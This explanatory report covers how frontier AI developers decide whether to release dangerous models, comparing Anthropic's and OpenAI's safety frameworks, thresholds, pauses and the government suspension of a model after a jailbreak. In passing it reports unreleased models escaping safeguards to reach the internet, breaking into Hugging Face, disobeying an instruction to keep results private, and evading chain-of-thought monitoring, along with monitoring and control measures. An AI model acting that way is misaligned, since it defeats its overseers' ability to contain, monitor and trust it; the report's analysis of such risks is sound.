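# How frontier AI developers decide on releasing dangerous models, and whether they can coordinate

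## What it means to release a model, and what makes a capability dangerous

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the current limit of capability. A few such companies, most of them in the United States and China, now build models that can find and exploit software flaws, help with work on dangerous germs, and do part of the work of designing the next model. Each time a developer finishes a model, it has to decide who may use it and for what. It mostly decides alone, under rules it wrote itself, but governments have begun to step in. In June 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, limited a new model to customers the Trump administration had approved, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. By the end of November the heads of OpenAI and its chief rival, Anthropic, were both publicly arguing for limits that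 would bind the whole industry, though whether competitors can keep such limits is a harder question.

### Levels of access

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are tuned during training. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Releasing a model means giving people outside the developer any form of access to it. In nearly every form of release except a public download, the file stays with the developer or on servers the developer trusts.

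Before releasing a model, a developer deploys it internally, often to write code for its successor. At this stage, only employees and anyone who breaks in could misuse the model, and the developer can record everything it does and switch it off. Before OpenAI widened internal use of its new top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, it built a central system named Control Room that watches its models' tasks and can stop them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). But developers monitor models partly by reading their chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning they write out before acting. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra evades such monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests.

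The next wider release is to vetted partners, typically security firms, infrastructure operators or research groups whose identity the developer has checked. Misuse would then require a dishonest employee at a partner or a stolen login. The developer can log partners' requests and close an account the same day, but it cannot take back what a partner has already learned, such as the location of a software flaw.

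The next level of release is a public product or an API (an interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model), with the most dangerous functions blocked. Anyone with a payment card can try to misuse the model, but they first have to get past the blocks, which is called jailbreaking, for instance by disguising the purpose of a request. The developer still sees the requests and responses, though these may not reveal a harmful purpose. The developer can also withdraw the model. In June 2026 Anthropic took two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline within days of unveiling them, to comply with a government directive, as O'Brien reported. Blocks can also hinder honest users. OpenAI concedes that its restrictions on GPT-6.2 hamper some legitimate research into software flaws.

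A full API offers the same model without those blocks. Customers can automate requests in bulk and build their own products on top, so the developer may see a customer's traffic without knowing who is behind it, though it can still cut the customer off. For their strongest models, Anthropic and OpenAI have tended to require an identity check for this level of access, which makes it a variant of vetted access. For example, on 9 November 2026 Anthropic put Claude Fable 5.2 on general sale and released Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

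PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* told banks in November that attackers now have the same tools as defenders, because OpenAI had started selling to the public models comparable to one it had reserved for vetted security teams two weeks earlier. The models may well be comparable, but Infobae reported that OpenAI had tightened the default restrictions so far that GPT-6.2 is less useful than the older GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. How much an attacker benefits depends on how well those restrictions hold. Both GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, and OpenAI had to adjust them.

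When a developer releases a model with open weights, it publishes the file, so anyone can download and run the model, and the developer cannot see what they do with it. A user with modest skill can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. The developer cannot withdraw the model, because copies sit on machines it does not know about. TecAdmin lists eight models for November 2026, from three American developers and one Chinese developer, and none of them came with open weights.

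### Three tracked capabilities, and a risk that needs no release

A capability is dangerous if it could cause severe harm when someone misuses it or when the model acts outside its instructions. Developers test in particular for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the document of test results that accompanies the model, has a chapter on each.

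One biological risk is that a model could help someone with a little laboratory training who is trying to grow a dangerous virus and keeps failing. Published papers describe the procedure but not the practical skill it requires. A model that could read this person's notes and identify the faulty step would provide help that now takes an experienced colleague. Chemical weapons raise the same concern about help with materials and synthesis. There is less public evidence for these risks than for cyberattacks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June 2026 only that biological risks "may soon follow" the cyber risks he considered already proven.

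OpenAI tested its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks by giving them flaws in the Chrome browser and in V8, the component that runs web pages' code, all of which had become public between June and August 2026. Infobae reported that GPT-6.2 Astra turned these known flaws into working attacks, in which the target computer executes whatever instructions the attacker chooses, in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. In a separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular, GPT-6.2 Astra also found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission. However, no model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

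Automated AI research does no harm by itself, but Amodei lists it among the things to test because it could accelerate the other risks. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in the autumn of 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The extreme form of this trend is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design and build their own more capable successors. Amodei said on 30 November that current models cannot yet do this without human involvement.

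Loss of control is a different sort of danger because it needs no malicious user and no release. The model acts against its developer's instructions, and people fail to notice or stop it. In September 2026 OpenAI delayed the training of its most powerful models after one of them, still unreleased, got around security safeguards and reached the internet without authorisation, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Unreleased models also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who described the newest unreleased models as difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Those people are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check the tests, but Anthropic's spokesperson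 did not dispute the general point and told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### Thresholds, safeguards and frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on dangerous capabilities. In it, the developer sets capability thresholds, the levels of a dangerous capability at which it must add safeguards or stop, and describes what it does when a model reaches one. Safeguards are the measures that keep the capability from causing harm: training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, limiting who gets access, and guarding the weights against theft.

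OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, uses two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, and rates only Astra as High in AI self-improvement. It sells both models to the public, so a Critical rating means that a model is too dangerous to release without safeguards OpenAI considers sufficient, not that it is too dangerous to release at all.

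### Delay, restriction, pause and pacing

Four different things a developer can do tend to reach the news as a "pause".

Delaying a release postpones outsiders' access to a finished model, but training continues and internal deployment may too. Under an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026, the federal government would vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release, with participation described as voluntary. A developer that took part would delay its release but could continue all its other work.

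A developer can restrict a release by giving access only to selected outside users, as with Mythos 5.2, or by giving everyone access with some functions blocked, as with GPT-6.2.

A pause is a temporary stop to training, internal deployment or release, with a condition for resuming. Anthropic announced a narrow one, covering a single training run, on 30 November 2026. It moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with progress on safety by then. Models already on sale stayed available, as Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Smaller-scale research inside the company also continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

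*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the AI industry should slow down enough to get through the present period safely, but rejects "stopping or pausing AI development" as infeasible and undesirable. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. The essay also announced a small experiment in pacing at Anthropic, which Amodei does not call a pause. For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, the model may not work on making future models more capable. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

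The word "pacing" came into wider use through *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier developers, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories asked the US government only to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberate pacing, and left open when anyone should use them. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman instead argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which is closer to capping AI's capability than to slowing its development.

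Reports easily confuse these acts. The UNN article covers the postponed training run and the 14-day wait, then adds that Anthropic has postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and "recently" suspended the release of new frontier models to the general public. It gives no dates for either, and the last claim is hard to reconcile with the general sale of Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier. The distinction matters because each act addresses different dangers. Withholding or restricting a release keeps a capability from outsiders who would misuse it, but does little about a model that escapes its test environment or about research that AI is speeding up inside the company. To address those dangers, the developer has to change how it trains the model and uses it internally.

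### The developers and the institutes that test their models

Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He gave this estimate to show that a six-week delay is a real sacrifice, so the estimate is not impartial. The main developers as of December 2026 are listed below.

In the United States:

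- OpenAI, in San Francisco, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, and released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November.
- Anthropic, also in San Francisco, makes the Claude models, and its shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November.
- Google builds the Gemini models through its subsidiary Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, and brought out three more Gemini 4 models in November.
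- Meta, the owner of Facebook, has published the weights of some of its models and kept others closed.
- xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes the Grok models.

In Europe:

- Mistral AI, in Paris, is the continent's best-known developer of general-purpose models and has published the weights of many of them.

In China:

- Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes the Qwen models, some with open weights; Qwen4-Max, of 16 November, is available only through an API.
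- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, became known worldwide for capable open-weight models.
- Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Zhipu, which makes GLM, also publish weights.

Several outside bodies test models or oversee the testing:

- METR studies how far AI models can carry out long tasks and AI research on their own, and since October has been assessing Anthropic's models and safety practices.
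- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, ran outside tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).
- Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by models, contributed tests to the same document.
- Irregular, a private security firm, tests models' ability to attack computer systems.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the US Department of Commerce, is the American government's testing body.
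- The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.
- The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of Chinese research institutions that acts as the country's counterpart to the foreign institutes.

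## How a developer decides whether to release a model

Before releasing a model, a developer's staff test it, compare the results with the capability thresholds in the company's safety framework, choose safeguards and put the case to someone senior. The developer then publishes its reasoning. Anthropic's framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026 and is the ninth version since September 2023. The biggest change across those versions was to what the company does when it cannot make a model safe enough in time.

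### From test results to thresholds

A developer tests a model several times because new abilities can appear during pretraining and again in later training. Under the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic had to run a full assessment whenever effective compute (the computing power spent on training, adjusted for more efficient algorithms) had grown fourfold, or after six months of later improvements. An earlier limit of three months had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Anthropic now produces its broadest reports every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly.

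Testers have to make a serious attempt to draw out everything a model can do, or they will underrate it. If they ask for a dangerous procedure once and get a poor answer, an attacker who asks ten times may still get a good one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of developers' frameworks, lists this practice, called full elicitation, among the features they share. Companies do not always manage it. Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers (Anthropic, 2026, version history). It had also finished one round of tests three days late. The company judged the risk from these lapses minimal.

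The staff then compare the results with the thresholds. Anthropic's first policy relied on tests the company had specified in advance. Since October 2024, its staff have instead had to use all the evidence to argue that a model is still far enough below a threshold, because fixed tests can miss new risks or indicate danger too early.

An argument leaves more room for judgement than a test score does. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but conceded that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. To compensate, it published an extra report on the risk of the model sabotaging the company's work. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi thought Anthropic had been right to release the model, but that its process was breaking down and was not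 on track to give a reliable answer for Opus 5.

The current definition of the AI research threshold helps explain the difficulty. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The threshold also counts as reached if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because AI is doing the research, and looks likely to increase further. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would fit two years' progress into one, an 81-fold gain. No single test measures such a rate, and Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

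METR's autumn estimate that Anthropic's pace had about doubled in a year is not directly comparable to that threshold, though it sounds close. METR looked at well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns capabilities overall and is set relative to the fastest extended progress before AI contributed much to research. In July Anthropic also specified that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools only keep progress steady while other sources of progress run out, however much the tools contribute.

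### Safeguards and sign-off

The safeguards depend on the threshold. For a model that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic uses its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Separate AI models called classifiers check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Vetted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also rewards outsiders who report jailbreaks and uses further controls to protect the model's weights from theft.

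Anthropic built an automated system that searches for jailbreaks to test its classifiers. The goal was for the system to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outside participants together in the rewards programmes Anthropic ran for its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, based on its own comparison.

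For more advanced models, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that, once AI can automate research, every developer be able to show that no user or employee, including the chief executive, could cause a catastrophe with the model. This would probably require security at about SL4, the fourth of five levels defined by the think tank RAND. At that point, Anthropic itself plans to keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, fund ambitious security research and test its models' behaviour systematically. It expects to lead the industry in these practices but says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced."

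Anthropic's specialists write their assessment in a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with development or release. Afterwards, they share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission.

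The board and the trust must both approve the report if Anthropic's case depends heavily on marginal risk, which is the argument that its model adds little danger because other developers' models already pose the same danger. If Anthropic makes this argument while considering the industry's overall risk high, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

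At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. So in both companies, executives who are also responsible for the business ordinarily make the final decision. This matters because commercial pressure can affect the review itself. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

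Developers publish the result in the new model's system card. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its public models and the riskiest internal ones. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic considers the expected harm from known misalignment low and thinks it very unlikely that severe, pervasive misalignment has gone unnoticed. If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The overall conclusion therefore depends mainly on the claim that no such misalignment exists. Anthropic lists ways this claim could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned Anthropic's methodology in one of its Risk Reports but agreed that the risk was low.

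### A case: chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Under version 3.4, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain a known weapon and use it, with potentially catastrophic results.

CB-2 is about better-equipped attackers, such as a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. To develop a new agent that could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, such a team would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model reaches CB-2 if the team could use it in place of that specialist throughout the work, from designing the agent to spreading it. The baseline is what the team could have done with only the best models of 2023, so it excludes any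 help from a rival's more recent model.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic assessed after rewriting its policy in February 2026. According to *Section 2* of hugobowne's online notes on the model's system card, Anthropic judged that the model had likely crossed the CB-1 threshold, because it could give specific, actionable information useful even to experts. Anthropic still concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low. Under the rewritten policy, crossing a threshold no longer determines the outcome by itself, and Anthropic gives more weight to the overall risk that remains once safeguards are in place. The conclusion that the risk was low involved judgement calls, because the model scored so highly on many of the tests that they could no longer measure how dangerous it was.

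When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it could argue for the release by comparing the model with earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports gains over Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use, mathematics and scientific reasoning, but finds it no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general sale. Anthropic had rated Fable 5's alignment risk very low, and it found no new worrying behaviour in Opus 5. Under the policy, a developer in this position has less to prove, because only a model significantly more capable than its predecessors needs a new published risk analysis.

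This saves work and is reasonable as long as the earlier assessment was sound. But if Anthropic misjudged Fable 5, it could repeat the mistake with every later model it compared with Fable 5. Comparing overall capability can also miss a gain in one dangerous field, so Anthropic still needs the specific tests for biology, cyberattacks and AI research.

Anthropic also changed the definition of CB-2 in May 2026, in version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The threshold previously described a model that assists moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. Anthropic called the new wording a clarification, but a model that made such a team much faster without replacing a leading specialist might have met the old definition and would not meet the new one.

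Anthropic changed its thresholds three times in just over three months, including revisions in April and July to its threshold for automated AI research. It published each change with a reason, and some of the old wording was too vague. But Anthropic defines the thresholds itself, and it is also the company that has to stay below them or add safeguards if it crosses them.

### Training, internal use and outside review

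Unreleased models can also do harm, so it matters whether a framework covers training and internal use. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted the results publicly. Models that write code for their successors could falsify results or steer researchers in the wrong direction, which would be much harder to notice than hacking.

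Under OpenAI's framework, if a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk before deploying it. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must already have safeguards in place during development, "irrespective of deployment plans."

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI added more detailed rules for training. Automated systems now check the activity of its stronger models whenever those models use tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or in tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.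 The monitoring increases the monitored work's computing use by an estimated 20%. In August, a significant number of tasks involving Astra were still on hold because OpenAI had not moved them to environments that met the new standards.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI tries above all to contain the model. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the post, reports that training environments for frontier models no longer have access to the live internet, and that Control Room can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. Once employees start using a model, they can give it access to the internet and to the company's code and internal messages, so OpenAI relies less on containment and more on the model's own behaviour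 and on monitoring.

During training, OpenAI also asks for a safety case, a written argument with evidence that a model behaves as intended. OpenAI concedes that this slows releases. A safety case made during training could reveal a problem before anyone outside the research team uses the model, whereas a review just before release cannot.

Anthropic approaches internal use mainly through reporting. Its Risk Reports must cover any internal model that it has found to pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. This includes, at least, models that carry out large-scale research with full autonomy. If such a model exceeds everything Anthropic has publicly analysed, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of that finding, so the model may already be in use internally when outsiders first read about it. The August Risk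 Report also describes a review before internal deployment. The policy requires Anthropic to follow the practices it describes in a Risk Report or disclose noteworthy departures from them, usually in the next report.

The documents that developers write to comply with the law can be narrower than their voluntary policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for California's and the EU's AI laws, covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but it covers internal use only where a model might evade oversight. According to thezvi, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that Anthropic's separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

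Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives outsiders a veto over an ordinary release. Anthropic usually asks trusted outside experts to comment on a draft Risk Report. It must commission a full external review only if the report covers a model above the automated research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or get all their income from companies like it, and they need the trust's approval.

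However, these reviewers receive the report after the chief executive has approved it, up to a week after the board does, and then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it wants to work towards completing the review before the board considers the report. For now, a critical review could embarrass the company or influence its next decision, but would probably come too late to stop the current one. Anthropic also shares complete reports with at least 200 employees, lets staff report breaches anonymously and, about once a year, commissions an outside check of whether it followed its own procedures.

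OpenAI uses independent evaluators to test safeguards and outside experts to advise its internal safety groups, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Evaluators with continuing access to a developer, as METR now has at Anthropic, can see more than reviewers of a finished report, but neither group approves releases.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published broadly similar frameworks. In its 2025 comparison, METR found that developers' policies share several features, including commitments to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready, and plans for internal and external oversight and regular updates. METR also stressed that each policy takes its own approach, so two companies with similar policies might make different decisions about the same model. Anthropic dropped its commitment to halt less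 than a year after the comparison.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic can change its policy without asking anyone outside the company. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the trust, and the company publishes the new version by the day it takes effect. OpenAI is also free to revise its framework. In August 2026, after finding that Astra might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, it announced that it was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

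Anthropic made its most important change on 24 February 2026. Until then, it had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. In its changelog entry for October 2024, Anthropic still called this "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards."

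Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as of May 2025, turned the pledge into a fairly clear test for deployment. Anthropic could deploy a model if it was far enough below the thresholds that existing safeguards were adequate. If the model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic first had to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and check that the model did not need stronger ones.

Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 partly as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable, and the Risk Reports give outsiders more to examine. But version 3.0 dropped the unconditional promise. Anthropic now lists the measures it will take whatever other developers do. It separately recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

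Anthropic gave up the pledge because it thinks the danger from AI depends on what all developers do. If one of them paused to work on safety while the others carried on with weak protections, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence the industry. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

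Some readers took version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy to mean that the company would pause only in the cases it listed. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could pause whenever it saw fit. The policy now says that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when it has no obligation to do so. The policy did not prevent the company from postponing a training run in November.

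But a freedom to pause is less useful to outsiders than a promise, because a broken promise is easier to identify. Under the old rule, anyone who learned that Anthropic had released a model above a threshold without the required safeguards could have called it a breach. Hardly anyone could show that the company had failed to consider a pause strongly enough.

Calvin makes much the same criticism. He says the new policy abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about the risks, and he lists this alongside its huge deals for computing power and its heavy spending to speed up AI research. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, whose president is the physicist Max Tegmark, has attacked Anthropic for racing towards AI that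 can build itself.

Amodei answered Calvin with a list of his own, which included delaying Mythos, filtering biological requests very strictly and supporting SB 53, California's AI safety law. thezvi accepts that these choices were substantial sacrifices for Anthropic, but thinks other legitimate considerations compelled several of them. The list is decent evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety. It does not replace the old pledge, which was meant to settle the hardest cases in advance, because Anthropic made each of these choices as the case came up.

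### When a competitor has a similar model

In place of the general pledge, Anthropic made promises that depend on its competitors, which have been in an appendix since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Under version 3.4 there are two situations in which it must delay:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The obligation lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead."
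- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument for it. It must then match or exceed the protection those competitors provide, and delay until it does.

If a single competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it but "will not necessarily delay AI development and deployment."

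None of this requires Anthropic to delay when a competitor has an equally capable model and poor safeguards, though Anthropic gave that situation as its reason for changing the policy. It could then go ahead on the argument from marginal risk, if the board and the trust approved. Anthropic also concedes that it will often have to judge which situation it is in without enough information to be sure.

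The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those above the automated research threshold. Techkoll, in an AI-written summary of a *Financial Times* report, wrote on 19 November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. If that part was the automated research threshold, the promises could now apply, but a second-hand summary is weak evidence.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows it to lower its own requirements in response to a competitor's release. When OpenAI announced the revised framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), it said the revision would bring stronger requirements for reducing severe risks. But according to The Decoder, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, "provided that overall risk levels do not increase."

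That condition limits the clause less than it might seem. Suppose a rival published the weights of a model that gives expert advice on growing dangerous viruses. OpenAI could then argue that relaxing its own restrictions would hardly raise the overall risk, since anyone could already get the same advice from the rival's model. That argument becomes easier to make the more reckless the rival's release is. It would be weaker if OpenAI's model were easier to use or reached many more people, but OpenAI itself would judge how much those differences matter.

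## Models withheld, restricted or withdrawn

OpenAI set an early precedent in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version. The model could continue almost any text a user typed, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Some researchers accused the company of exaggerating the danger. OpenAI published the smallest of four versions immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Because OpenAI was publishing the weights, which it could not take back, it could only choose when to publish each version. In 2026 developers mostly keep the weights of their strongest models private, so they can also choose who gets access to which functions.

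Anthropic delayed a model for a much shorter time in February 2025. Its safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to be released, might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were preparing releases, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which retells a Bloomberg account. He ordered more tests anyway and later called the decision "painful". After almost a week, the testers concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

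### Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 the tests have more often confirmed the worry. In April, Anthropic announced its own decision not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was too good at hacking. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that the company gave access only to a select group of companies, under its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could strengthen their defences first.

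The public got access to a model of this class about two months later, on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic also gave a small number of Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates Mythos 5 above every other model, and above all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had therefore doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch. Fable 5's classifiers blocked dangerous requests, ambiguous ones and a wide range of requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic also kept customers' data for 30 days to help investigate jailbreaks, although some customers disliked this.

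So Anthropic released the model because it trusted its new blocks, not because it had decided that the hacking ability was less dangerous than it had thought. It still restricts the Mythos versions, which lack some of those blocks, and by early December 2026 it had done so for about eight months.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This applied even to the company's own foreign employees. The order did not bar Americans, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to *Fable's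 return and fallout*, no government had previously caused a developer to cut off the public's access to a model.

Lutnick and Anthropic gave different accounts of the reason for the directive. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no specific details, and said it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. These accounts are compatible, since a jailbreak would matter more if a hostile military could use it.

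Anthropic later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If those results are right, the suspension did very little to limit what attackers could do.

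The dispute was partly about what counts as a serious jailbreak. Outside testers and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous functions. Anthropic considered the Amazon technique narrow, and argued that withdrawing models over findings of this kind would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. But an official who sees one successful bypass cannot immediately know how much else it unlocks, and most of the public evidence that the Amazon technique was harmless comes from Anthropic.

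The government's reasoning is harder to assess. At a congressional hearing covered by S&P Global (2026), a lawmaker asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. No other department had reviewed the order, and he said the law did not require this. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he referred to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's testing body. Yet according to Anthropic, researchers at that centre tested the original and improved safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

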